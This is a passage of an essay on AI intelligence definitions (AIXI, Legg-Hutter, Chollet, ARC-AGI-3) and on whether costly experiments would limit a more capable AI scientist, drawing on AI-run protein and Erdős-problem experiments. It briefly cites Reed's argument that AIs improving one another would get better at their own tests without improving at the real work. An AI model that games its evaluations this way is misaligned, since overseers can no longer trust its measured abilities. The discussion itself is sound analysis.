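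1. GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes, and a program rejected any that the robots couldn't carry out.
2. Robots mixed each recipe four times, in drops of 20 microlitres, on plates with 384 small wells.
3. The plates usually sat in an incubator for 20 hours. A machine then measured how brightly each well glowed, which shows how much protein it contains.
4. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next batch.

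GPT-5 and the robots tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in six rounds over six months. The whole project tested about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best recipe another laboratory had published.

The saving came from a new mixture that cost about 23% less per litre and produced 27% more protein per litre. GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the lower cost per litre, because every well received the same fixed amounts of lysate and DNA, both lower than in the earlier recipe. All the other ingredients together made up less than 9% of the earlier recipe's cost, so more than half of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA.

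It is also unclear how much each change to the experiment contributed to the higher yield. After the third round, the researchers switched to a different DNA template, improved the lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the other laboratory's paper, all at the same time. The results then improved sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the improvement covers only one protein and one version of the method. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, six appeared in amounts large enough to see in a standard test.

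The ingredients cost very little. The 580 plates hold about 4.5 litres of mixture, which would cost about $7,500 at the price of the earlier recipe, not counting the plates, robots, staff or GPT-5. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and disposable equipment, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in such laboratories.

People still wrote the instructions that controlled the robots, prepared the lysate, loaded and unloaded materials, and bought the extra reagents that GPT-5 suggested. They also repeated the most promising experiments by hand in larger tubes. In the first round, identical mixtures gave such different results that GPT-5 noted the problem, and staff had to find out which liquids the robots were dispensing badly. Only two of the 480 plates had a fundamental flaw in GPT-5's experimental designs. In one of them, a unit conversion error filled the wells with only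 sugar.

Incubation explains very little of the six months. Six periods of 20 hours add up to five days. The rest of the time went on preparing materials, running hundreds of plates through shared machines, and improving the process between rounds. Better organisation could therefore make such a project much faster, but six successive rounds would still need those five days unless somebody shortened the incubation. (On some plates they did, by shaking the mixture for six hours.)

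Zhen Zhang and colleagues at MIT (2025) used an automated laboratory to search for a better fuel-cell catalyst. In three months they ran 3,500 electrochemical tests on more than 900 chemical combinations and found an eight-element catalyst that delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Ju Li, one of the project's leaders, called the system an assistant and said human researchers were still indispensable.

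Engineers can also get more information from each experiment. A group at North Carolina State University reported in 2025 that it could collect at least ten times as much data by measuring a chemical reaction continuously as the mixture flowed through a tube. Earlier systems took a single measurement after the reaction finished.

### Sixty-eight problems of Erdős

In mathematics, an AI model's trials can consist entirely of computation. Bloom, who runs a website listing the hundreds of problems Erdős posed, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He and Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, without human help. Each attempt could cost up to $300 and last up to 72 hours.

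To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that each solution cost about $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate.

OpenAI hadn't published GPT-6 Astra's prices yet, so the researchers used those of an older model. The real prices were about twice as high, and at those prices each failed attempt cost between $545 and $572. The researchers later corrected the scores by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices. This excluded a third success, which had cost $405.

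GPT-6 Astra also had many further attempts, often with larger budgets. The table covers every problem it solved and the 56 others it attempted more than once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

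The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems cost $1,586 in total. But all the attempts cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solved problem, because nobody knew beforehand which problems GPT-6 Astra could solve. Even this is thousands of times less than George3d6's figure.

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, while 1, 2, 3 doesn't, because 1 + 2 = 3. With $n$ numbers, doubling each time gives a largest number of $2^{n-1}$. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, and GPT-6 Astra disproved this. It had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers to draw on, so the $405 it spent doesn't include the cost of decades of work by other people.

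The price of a successful attempt is of little use unless we also know how many attempts failed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts in early 2026, when the success rate was only 1% to 2% and the solved problems tended to be easier ones. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that companies announce their successes but often don't disclose their failures or how much computing they used.

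These figures also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. In December, djbinder wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that AI systems had solved, or helped people solve, dozens of open problems in a few months.

Lean checks each attempted proof automatically, which saves time and money when so many fail. In First Proof, a separate test that allowed proofs in ordinary language, thirty experts had to referee 39 submissions. But writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem that an OpenAI model settled in 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a known result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model may therefore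 find a correct argument, but the money may run out before it can finish the Lean version.

People also have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten solutions that OpenAI announced in August, which had passed Lean's checks but not peer review. Somebody then has to work out whether the proof contains a useful new idea, and the $220,000 doesn't pay for that.

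Computational trials are also getting cheaper quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of at least four every year. If the cost fell fourfold each year for six years, the $220,000 search would cost about $54. Incubating a plate would still take as long as it does now, unless the chemistry changed.

### How much of the price is physics

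Physics sets a minimum for part of the electricity that a computer uses. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

$$k_B T \ln 2$$

of energy as heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.4 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per degree, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is roughly $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A joule is about the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, so it could pay for erasing more than 300 billion billion bits.

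Erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy because it merges two possible states into one. A memory cell that may hold 0 or 1 always holds 0 afterwards, and the lost uncertainty has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings. A calculation that can be run backwards erases nothing, so the limit doesn't apply to it, and a computer running one could in principle use even less energy.

Today's computers use far more energy than the physical minimum. A chip of the kind DeepSeek used draws about 700 watts. At a third of its top speed, it does about $3 \times 10^{14}$ arithmetic operations per second, so each operation uses about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ joules. That is roughly 800 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Even if every operation had to erase 1,000 bits, the chip would use about 800,000 times the minimum.

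Electricity is also a small part of the cost. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 hours of chip time, which at 700 watts per chip is about 71,000 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost $7,100, or 3.5% of DeepSeek's $202,000 cost figure, though cooling and other equipment would add to this. Most of the rest pays for the chips and the buildings that house them.

Physical experiments have other minimum energy requirements because they do more than process information. To make a Higgs boson, for example, a collider must supply at least the energy contained in the particle's mass, about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ joules. That is trillions of times Landauer's minimum, but a million Higgs bosons would contain only enough energy to lift an apple two centimetres. In a normal year of operation, CERN uses about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours, or nearly $5 \times 10^{15}$ joules. Almost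 all of that is used to run the machinery, including magnets that must stay at −271 °C to steer the beams, and very few collisions produce a Higgs boson.

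## Whether a definition of intelligence should charge for exploration

Finding the Higgs boson cost roughly a hundred million times as much as disproving a conjecture of Erdős, and AIXI's formula includes neither cost. George3d6 concluded that AIXI is not a usable account of intelligence, assuming that such an account has to count the resources a learner uses. AIXI's formula does count the steps and reward that its trials use up, so his objection applies better to its computation, which the formula leaves out, than to its exploration. Still, anyone comparing real learners has to decide how heavily to count the resources a trial uses, because that can change which learner ranks higher.

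### How Legg and Hutter score an agent

AIXI is a single agent, and a definition of intelligence should also rank ordinary ones. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a score that does this. (Shane Legg was Hutter's doctoral student at the time.) They began with an informal definition, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

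$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of an agent with policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is again the length of the shortest program for the environment, so simpler environments get more weight, as in AIXI's prior. The set $E$ contains every computable environment in which the total reward can't exceed 1.

Legg and Hutter worked out how some simple agents would compare. An agent that acts at random gets a very low score. One that takes the action with the best record 90% of the time, and a random action otherwise, does better because it can use simple patterns. It also beats Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which can only play chess. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it is defined to maximise this same weighted sum.

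Exploration affects the score only through the reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets a note only by saying yes, so saying no to find out what happens costs $10, and the score reflects that. The score doesn't reflect how long the player thinks or what it costs to run the game.

In another example, Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly learns to get a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and gets 1.0 in every cycle after that. After 100 cycles, the quick agent has 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads by 936 to 900. Which one is better depends on how much we value early reward. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose one discount rate for every environment, so they limited the total reward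 instead. An agent that explores for a long time then loses a lot of reward in an environment that gives it early, but little in one that gives it late.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that counting reward from the first step favours agents that learn quickly. He also considers counting only later reward, since even an intelligent agent needs time to learn about a new environment. Under that rule, reward lost to exploration before counting begins would not lower an agent's score, but Legg and Hutter didn't adopt it.

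### An ideal that no machine can reach

In *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues (2013) raise the more basic objection that AIXI can't make a single decision in this universe because it is uncomputable. They trace the problem to Legg and Hutter's definition, which doesn't mention limited resources.

But a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches its end. We can say which of two refrigerators is colder, although neither can reach absolute zero. Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score, including very unintelligent ones.

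Working out the score is harder, because no program can compute $K(\mu)$ exactly. Legg and Hutter think a definition can be acceptable even if it can't be computed exactly, and compare it with the definition of randomness. If we called a sequence random whenever it passed a fixed list of statistical tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. They think it better to define randomness as the absence of any pattern, accept that nobody can check for every pattern, and keep improving the tests. To test intelligence, they suggested generating environments at random as programs and averaging an agent's results. Legg and Veness built a test along these lines in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), though they acknowledged that it wasn't straightforward.

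Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still defend the ideal as a limit that real systems can approach. Some algorithms that approximate AIXI are sure to improve with more computation, although the crudest need rapidly growing amounts of it for each small gain. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which also isn't a guide to building an engine. They concede that modern AI mostly hasn't come from this theory. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) had already called the practical methods derived from it "a mere shadow" of the original.

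So the score means something even though no machine can be AIXI. Legg and Hutter deliberately ignored resources, calling resource limits in a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already faces them, and the definition needn't mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. We also don't usually judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

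The rat example is a good argument against dividing by brain size, but the claim that limits are superfluous is weaker. In this framework the environment waits for each action, so two machines that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a second per action and the other takes a century. Both machines could exist, but only the faster one could help a doctor treat a dying patient. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They regard efficient computation as an important goal for AI research, but not as part of the definition of intelligence.

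They do reward an agent for learning from less data, so they agree with George3d6 that a good learner should economise on trials.

### When an ignored cost changes the ranking

A defender of AIXI on LessWrong compared it to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics. Physicists can ignore friction when a track is very smooth because the error shrinks as the friction does. Ignoring the cost of exploration in a definition of intelligence is riskier if that cost changes which agent ranks best.

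Suppose a chemist has 100 days and a large supply of untried catalysts. Each catalyst has a fixed daily yield between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. One agent tries nine catalysts for a day each, then uses the best of them for the other 91 days. Another agent tries four. The best of $n$ catalysts has an average yield of $n/(n+1)$, so an agent that tries $n$ of them and pays a fee of $f$ per trial can expect a total of

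$$0.5\,n + (100-n)\,\frac{n}{n+1} - f n.$$

| Fee per trial | Nine trials | Four trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4 | 78.8 |
| 0.1 | 85.5 | 78.4 |
| 1 | 77.4 | 74.8 |
| 2 | 68.4 | 70.8 |
| 5 | 41.4 | 58.8 |

The ranking of the two agents reverses at a fee of about 1.5. Someone who ignores a lower fee will get the totals slightly wrong but still pick the better agent, while someone who ignores a higher fee will pick the worse one.

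AIXI can avoid this mistake because it chooses how many trials to run. The best plan that fixes the number in advance has 13 trials with no fee and 5 with a fee of 2. If the fee is deducted from AIXI's reward, and the programs it considers credible predict this, AIXI will likewise run fewer trials. It also stays at the top of Legg and Hutter's ranking, because the ranking is based on the same reward that AIXI maximizes.

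If the laboratory pays the fee and never deducts it from the reward, the agent has no reason to run fewer trials. At a fee of 2, an agent that ran 13 trials would end with 61.3 after fees, well below the 70.8 of the agent that ran only four. At a fee of 0.1, it would still come out ahead, with 86.0 to 78.4. Ignoring the fee is therefore an idealisation that does little harm when the fee is small, and deducting the fee from the reward corrects it.

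Lowering the charge for computation would not reduce the error for AIXI, because its formula requires an infinite amount of computation. Any charge per unit above zero, however small, would make the total charge for each decision infinite.

For AIXI*tl*, the cut-down version, the error does shrink, but very slowly. With programs of up to 100 bits, one cycle takes at least $2^{100}$ steps. Even if each program ran for only one step, a cycle would cost over two trillion dollars on the chips that DeepSeek used, at $2 an hour. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year over the long run. At that rate, the price of a cycle would take nearly 70 years to fall to $2.

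Legg and Hutter's score has another difficulty with fees, because the choice of universal computer can act as an unstated exchange rate. The score covers every computable environment, including versions of the catalyst problem with every fee a program could specify, and the weights of these versions, like AIXI's prior, depend on the computer. Hibbard proved that, for any environment, somebody can construct a universal computer that gives it a weight of one half and makes the combined weight of all the others as small as they like. Once rewards are rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, the agent that tries nine catalysts can have the higher overall score if the version without a fee gets that weight, and the agent that tries four can if the version with a fee of 2 gets it.

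*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects weighting those environments by simplicity. The objection to this weighting seems a better reason to distrust the score than the claim that it does not penalize exploration.

### Definitions that count resources

Other definitions of intelligence take into account how much experience the learner needed. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Its formula gives a learner a higher score for handling situations that its experience didn't prepare it for, and divides by the sum of its built-in knowledge and its experience. If two learners do equally well, one with 100 bits of relevant built-in knowledge and 900 bits of experience therefore gets the same score as one with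 500 bits of each.

That one-for-one exchange is a choice, and so are the weights on different tasks. Chollet's formula counts the relevant information a trial provides, not what the trial costs. A patient in a drug study counts the same as a game of Go if both provide the same amount of relevant information, even though the patient may cost $41,000. Chollet mentioned that other versions could count computation, time, energy and risk.

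Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) called a program *bounded optimal* if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in a given class of environments. Their definition has no separate penalty for thinking, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs, and thinking lowers performance only through the delay it causes.

Suppose a machine must sort a letter every two seconds. A quick program reads the address in one second and is right 80% of the time, while a careful one takes three seconds and is right 95% of the time. The quick program is better, because the careful one misses every deadline. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program takes 1.5 seconds and becomes the better one. Judging programs by how well they perform on a particular machine takes account of computation time, which AIXI ignores, and still counts exploration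 as lost reward. But there is no longer a single best agent, because which agent is best depends on the machine, the environments and the chosen goal.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe (2010) included physical time in a test based on Legg and Hutter's score. The tester can stop the test at any moment and still have an estimate of the agent's intelligence. An agent that thinks for a long time about each action gets fewer interactions before the test ends, so it has fewer chances to learn. How much this matters depends on how long the test runs.

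Steunebrink and colleagues count three resources: energy, time, and input (the information a machine takes in through its sensors). They measure time with an outside clock, so a faster processor or a better-written program can reduce the time counted. For example, someone who has just learned to tie shoelaces may need ten seconds, then get down to three with practice, without learning anything new about knots. Legg and Hutter's score would not reflect that improvement if the environment waited for the agent to act.

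Each goal comes with a limit on each resource, and a machine fails as soon as it exceeds any limit. If the chemist's budget covers six trials, the agent that tries nine catalysts fails, even if the ninth is excellent. Within the limits, using less of a resource is better, but Steunebrink and colleagues give no general rule for trading energy against time. In the example without a fee, they could report a yield of 86.4 for nine trials and 78.8 for four, and let the chemist decide whether the extra yield is worth five more trials.

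*Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (Raj, 2012) gives the definition closest to what George3d6 seems to have wanted. Under this definition, someone sets a target cost for learning to achieve a group of goals, and an agent learns efficiently if the cost of its exploration stays within that target in at least half of repeated attempts. The cost includes energy, elapsed time and possibly other things, which Raj adds together without saying how to weigh energy against time. Even this definition counts computing steps only through the time and energy they use.

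*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) argues that developers should optimise the time a machine takes to solve problems. If a program can check answers, as Lean does with proofs, a machine can solve any solvable problem by trying every possible answer in turn. This would take an absurdly long time, but the machine wouldn't need to learn any mathematics. A machine with no insight may therefore get full marks on a test that ignores time.

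Leonid Levin and Solomonoff showed that a universal solver needs at most $2^{\ell}$ times as long as the best specialised program for a task, where $\ell$ is the length of that program in bits. For a program of 100 bits, the factor is about $10^{30}$. Achille and Soatto build on this result, showing that each bit of relevant information from past data can halve the solver's time. Sixty such bits would reduce the factor to about a trillion.

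Their argument is mainly about thinking, because checking an answer by computer is more computation. If every check were a trial on a patient, trying every answer would use up patients as well as computation. They want the user to set the exchange rate between time and accuracy when using the system, rather than fixing it in advance, because the right balance depends on the task, the environment and the user.

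This seems right, because no single rate would suit everybody. A firm may be willing to run a program for another month if that makes its new chip 10% faster, but a driver whose brakes have failed can't wait. A definition can count exploration against an agent, as George3d6 wanted, but it can't rank agents like the two with the catalysts by intelligence until somebody sets a rate.

### A test that charges for actions

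In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which Chollet co-founded, chose how much exploration should count against a player and built a new test around that choice. The test consists of small video games that no player has seen before. The player looks at a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

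To rule out blind search, the developers ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they beat no level after the introductory one. People can solve all the games, most in a few minutes. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for their own evaluations, and 55 reserved for a competition.

If an agent finishes a level in $a$ actions, its score for that level is

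$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the human baseline. This is the upper median among people playing the game for the first time, which means the higher of the two middle values if the number of players is even. The score for a level can't exceed 115%, and later levels carry more weight. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps only 25% of the credit. One that takes ten times as many keeps 1%.

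Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions heavily penalizes wasteful exploration, and it can also change how agents rank. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on each of two equally weighted levels. One agent takes 30 actions on each level, and another takes 20 on one and 80 on the other. The first agent scores higher without the square (67% to 62.5%) but lower with it (44% to 53%).

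The ARC Prize Foundation argues that counting actions covers data, time, computation and risk in a single number. The count covers data well, and it covers risk to some extent, because an agent that acts less has fewer chances to do damage. But it doesn't cover computation, because reasoning and using software tools don't count as actions, and the game pauses while the agent thinks. The test therefore treats exploration much as AIXI does.

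*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the hope that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system scored 12.58% in a July 2025 preview, while most of the roughly 1,200 human players succeeded. The organisers released the full test, which was new and much larger, in March 2026. No leading general-purpose model reached 1% at release, but scores then rose quickly.

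| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The July score comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both September scores from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A *harness* is the software that shows a model each new grid, manages the record of what has happened so far, and passes the model's actions back to the game. The Standard harness is the same whichever company made the model, so the organisers use it to compare models on equal terms. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what information its model has available during a long task.

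The gap of 37 percentage points is therefore not progress over time, as The Next Web stressed in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Memory probably explains much of it. An agent that loses track of what it has tried will repeat trials, as the coin tosser did in the 20 rooms, and because the ratio is squared, each repetition lowers the score considerably. If GPT-6 Astra had exceeded the human baseline by the same proportion on every level, a score of 62.7% would mean it took about 26% more actions than the baseline, and 99.9% would mean it took almost exactly as many. OpenAI says its model saturates the test, while the organisers say they aren't claiming that the model is an AGI.

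Neither score measures how much computation the model used between moves. An agent that spent a thousand dollars on computation to save one action would score higher, unless it had already reached the cap.

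## Whether costly experiments would hold back a much more capable learner

George3d6 also concluded that even a science-fiction AGI would be only a slightly better scientist, because its experiments would still take time and money. Whether he was right depends on how much of a research project consists of experiments and how far a more capable learner could reduce them.

Suppose a project takes people two years, with one year spent thinking and one year running experiments. A learner that thinks instantly still needs the year of experiments, so it is only twice as fast as people. If it also chooses its experiments so well that it needs only a tenth as many, it finishes in about five weeks and is 20 times as fast as people.

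In general, suppose experiments take up a share $e$ of the time, and the learner thinks $s$ times as fast and cuts the time for experiments by a factor of $c$. Then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-e}{s} + \dfrac{e}{c}}.$$

If thinking is instant, this becomes $c/e$. (Computer scientists know the case $c = 1$ as Amdahl's law, which shows how little a program gains from extra processors if part of it can't use them.)

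| Share of time spent on experiments | Speed-up from instant thinking alone | With experiments also cut tenfold | With experiments also cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11 | 111 |

If "slightly better" means 20% faster, experiments would have to take up five sixths of the time, and the learner would have to be unable to reduce the time they take at all. Halving that experiment time would make the learner 2.4 times as fast.

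The share of a project's time spent waiting on experiments varies widely. In GPT-5's six months of protein experiments, incubation took five days, so a learner that did everything else instantly would have been about 36 times as fast. Such a learner would gain much less in a cancer study that measures survival after three years. But people disagree most about $c$, the factor by which intelligence can reduce the experiments themselves.

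### Reasons to expect a tight limit

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the word *thinkism* in 2008 for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His main example was ageing. He argued that nobody can work out why cells age just by thinking about it, because most of the necessary data don't exist yet and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also argued that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

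Kelly's argument shows that a learner needs some experiments, but not that it needs as many as we do. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson nearly fifty years before anybody detected it, so experimenters knew what to look for, but they still had to build the Large Hadron Collider to find it.

New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people or organisations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow anybody to scale these experiments up quickly. This is a good argument about drugs and taxes, but a chemist can test catalysts without such permission. People can also loosen this social limit by changing the rules or cutting the paperwork, as the organisers of the RECOVERY trial did, but an AI can't decide to do so by itself, however intelligent it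 is.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that a learner can't get good at most things without practising them, and that practice requires slow and expensive activity in the real world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Reed thinks AIs that improved one another inside a data centre would get better at their own tests without getting much better at the work the tests are supposed to represent.

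Reed's best point is that most kinds of work leave little data to learn from. Programmers leave behind the code itself, but most other work leaves behind only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Getting more out of each example doesn't help a learner that has no examples. He doubts that simulation can fill the gap, partly because nobody knows what millions of customers want until those customers choose.

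One reply is that an AI could learn on the job, outside the data centre, as people do. Reed answers that its designers would need a varied set of real problems to tell whether they had found a good way for it to do this. His argument was more persuasive in May 2026, when he wrote it, than by September, when GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in not many more actions than people need. But those games give quick, clear feedback, while a negotiation or a company's new strategy may not.

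Many copies of an AI could also practise in thousands of firms at once and pool what they learned. Reed would probably not object to this, since he expects superintelligence to come from wide deployment. He argues against expecting it to arrive suddenly from a laboratory, but his argument gives little support to the idea that a superintelligence would be only slightly better than a human scientist.

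### Reasons to expect a loose one

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns of disaster from superhuman AI. The book's website answers this objection under the title *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* It accepts that minds a thousand times as fast as ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times as fast. Its example is a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, which makes the whole trip only 2.5 times as fast.

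But a clever shopper can also spend less time in the shop. The website's answer lists several ways in which thinking can replace experiments or shorten them:

- notice that earlier observations already settle the question
- find a faster test that is about as reliable
- run many quick, unreliable tests side by side in place of a slow, reliable one
- test many things at once and untangle the results afterwards
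- build something that does the experiments faster, such as a bacterium that makes every drug the learner wants to try
- build a device that works whichever of the leading guesses is true, and skip the test

Some of these methods work. Testing many things at once, for example, can reduce the number of experiments in a study of 100 variables from 99 to seven. But most of the methods have limits. Nobody has built the bacterium. If a quick test is ten times as noisy as a slow one, the learner needs a hundred times as many quick tests to be as precise. A device that handles ten possibilities may be practical, but 20 independent yes-or-no uncertainties produce more than a million combinations.

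The same answer compares software with space probes. Programmers can change their code in seconds, so they write something that half works, see where it breaks and fix it. Engineers can't do this with a probe on its way to Mars, so they spend far more time getting the design right. They also fit the probe with general-purpose instruments they can control from Earth, so that a new idea for an experiment doesn't require a new spacecraft. People already think more and test less when tests are expensive, and a more intelligent learner could presumably replace even more tests with thinking.

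Two failures on Mars missions show the limits of this argument. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another expected metric ones. More careful thought would have saved it. The InSight lander, which arrived in 2018, carried a probe meant to hammer itself several metres into the ground. It barely got below the surface because the soil clumped together and gave it too little friction. Better engineers might have designed a probe for more kinds of soil, but, as with the worn pinball table, they couldn't have learned exactly what the soil at the landing site was like without sending something there.

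The Human Genome Project is a less convincing example. The answer presents it as a case of intelligent people finding and removing bottlenecks, because the project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. But finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is only a 15% speed-up, which is about what George3d6 would have predicted. More impressively, researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. A learner that had those methods from the start might have finished several times faster, but it is unclear how much of the earlier work it would have needed to develop them.

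As its last example, the answer states that Einstein's theory of general relativity waited eight years for a test on new data, the solar eclipse of 1919. It adds that the wait held up no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's couldn't. The wait was eight years only if we count from 1911, when Einstein first predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight. That prediction was half the correct value. He corrected it in 1915, when he completed the theory, without any measurement of bent starlight.

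The history supports the argument even better than the website's version does. Einstein fixed a wrong prediction by thinking, but he was looking for a general law and had generations of planetary measurements to work from. A learner that wants to know whether a new drug damages the liver usually has no comparable record.

### Intelligence with diminishing returns

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a middle position in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggested asking how much a little more intelligence helps with a problem when other factors also limit progress. These factors include slow processes in the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He thought intelligence would find ways around some of them over time, for example by inventing better laboratory methods. He guessed that AI could fit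 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

To become about ten times faster overall, a learner that could think instantly would still have to reduce the time it spends on experiments. If experiments originally took up half of its time, it would have to cut that time fivefold. If they took up 90%, it would have to cut it ninefold.

Amodei argued that much of the progress in biology comes from a few powerful tools, such as cheap DNA sequencing, and that more talented researchers could find such tools much faster. He also thought that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. Larger effects do take fewer patients to detect. Comparing drugs that cure 50% and 60% of patients takes about 540 patients, but about 50 are enough if the better drug cures 80%. A learner that designs better drugs therefore needs smaller trials, even if it knows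 no more about running trials than we do. It would still have to wait as long to see whether each patient survives. Amodei's tenfold estimate is also only a guess, and his company sells the technology.

Genewein and colleagues list frictions that could slow the development of superintelligence and pair each with something that might overcome it. One friction is that research gets harder as a field uses up its easy discoveries. They cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. If AIs could do the work, a company might start 20 times as many copies within hours by moving computing power from other jobs. But they point out that extra copies would help only with the thinking. Even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for their experiments, which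 may have to get larger as the field advances.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a hypothesis that AI systems trained on human writing can't easily form fundamentally new concepts. They think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on just as much text, but all of it from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. If the hypothesis is right, a superintelligence would have to form new concepts from raw observations and check them against the physical world. The speed of chemical reactions and of moving heavy objects would then limit how fast it could advance.

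Yudkowsky's story about the alien message rests on nearly the opposite intuition, and neither side has tested its intuition by experiment. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know how serious the barrier is. They suggest that better hypotheses could reduce the number of experiments needed, and that a large group of AIs might be far more capable than people even if no single AI could get past the barrier.

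### Better predictions and fewer tests

The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl (2023) modelled how better hypotheses reduce the need for experiments. In their model, called *prioritised search*, an inventor has a huge number of possible designs and must run a costly test to find out whether one works. A predictive model ranks the designs by their chance of success. The inventor tests them in that order until one works or further tests no longer seem worth the cost.

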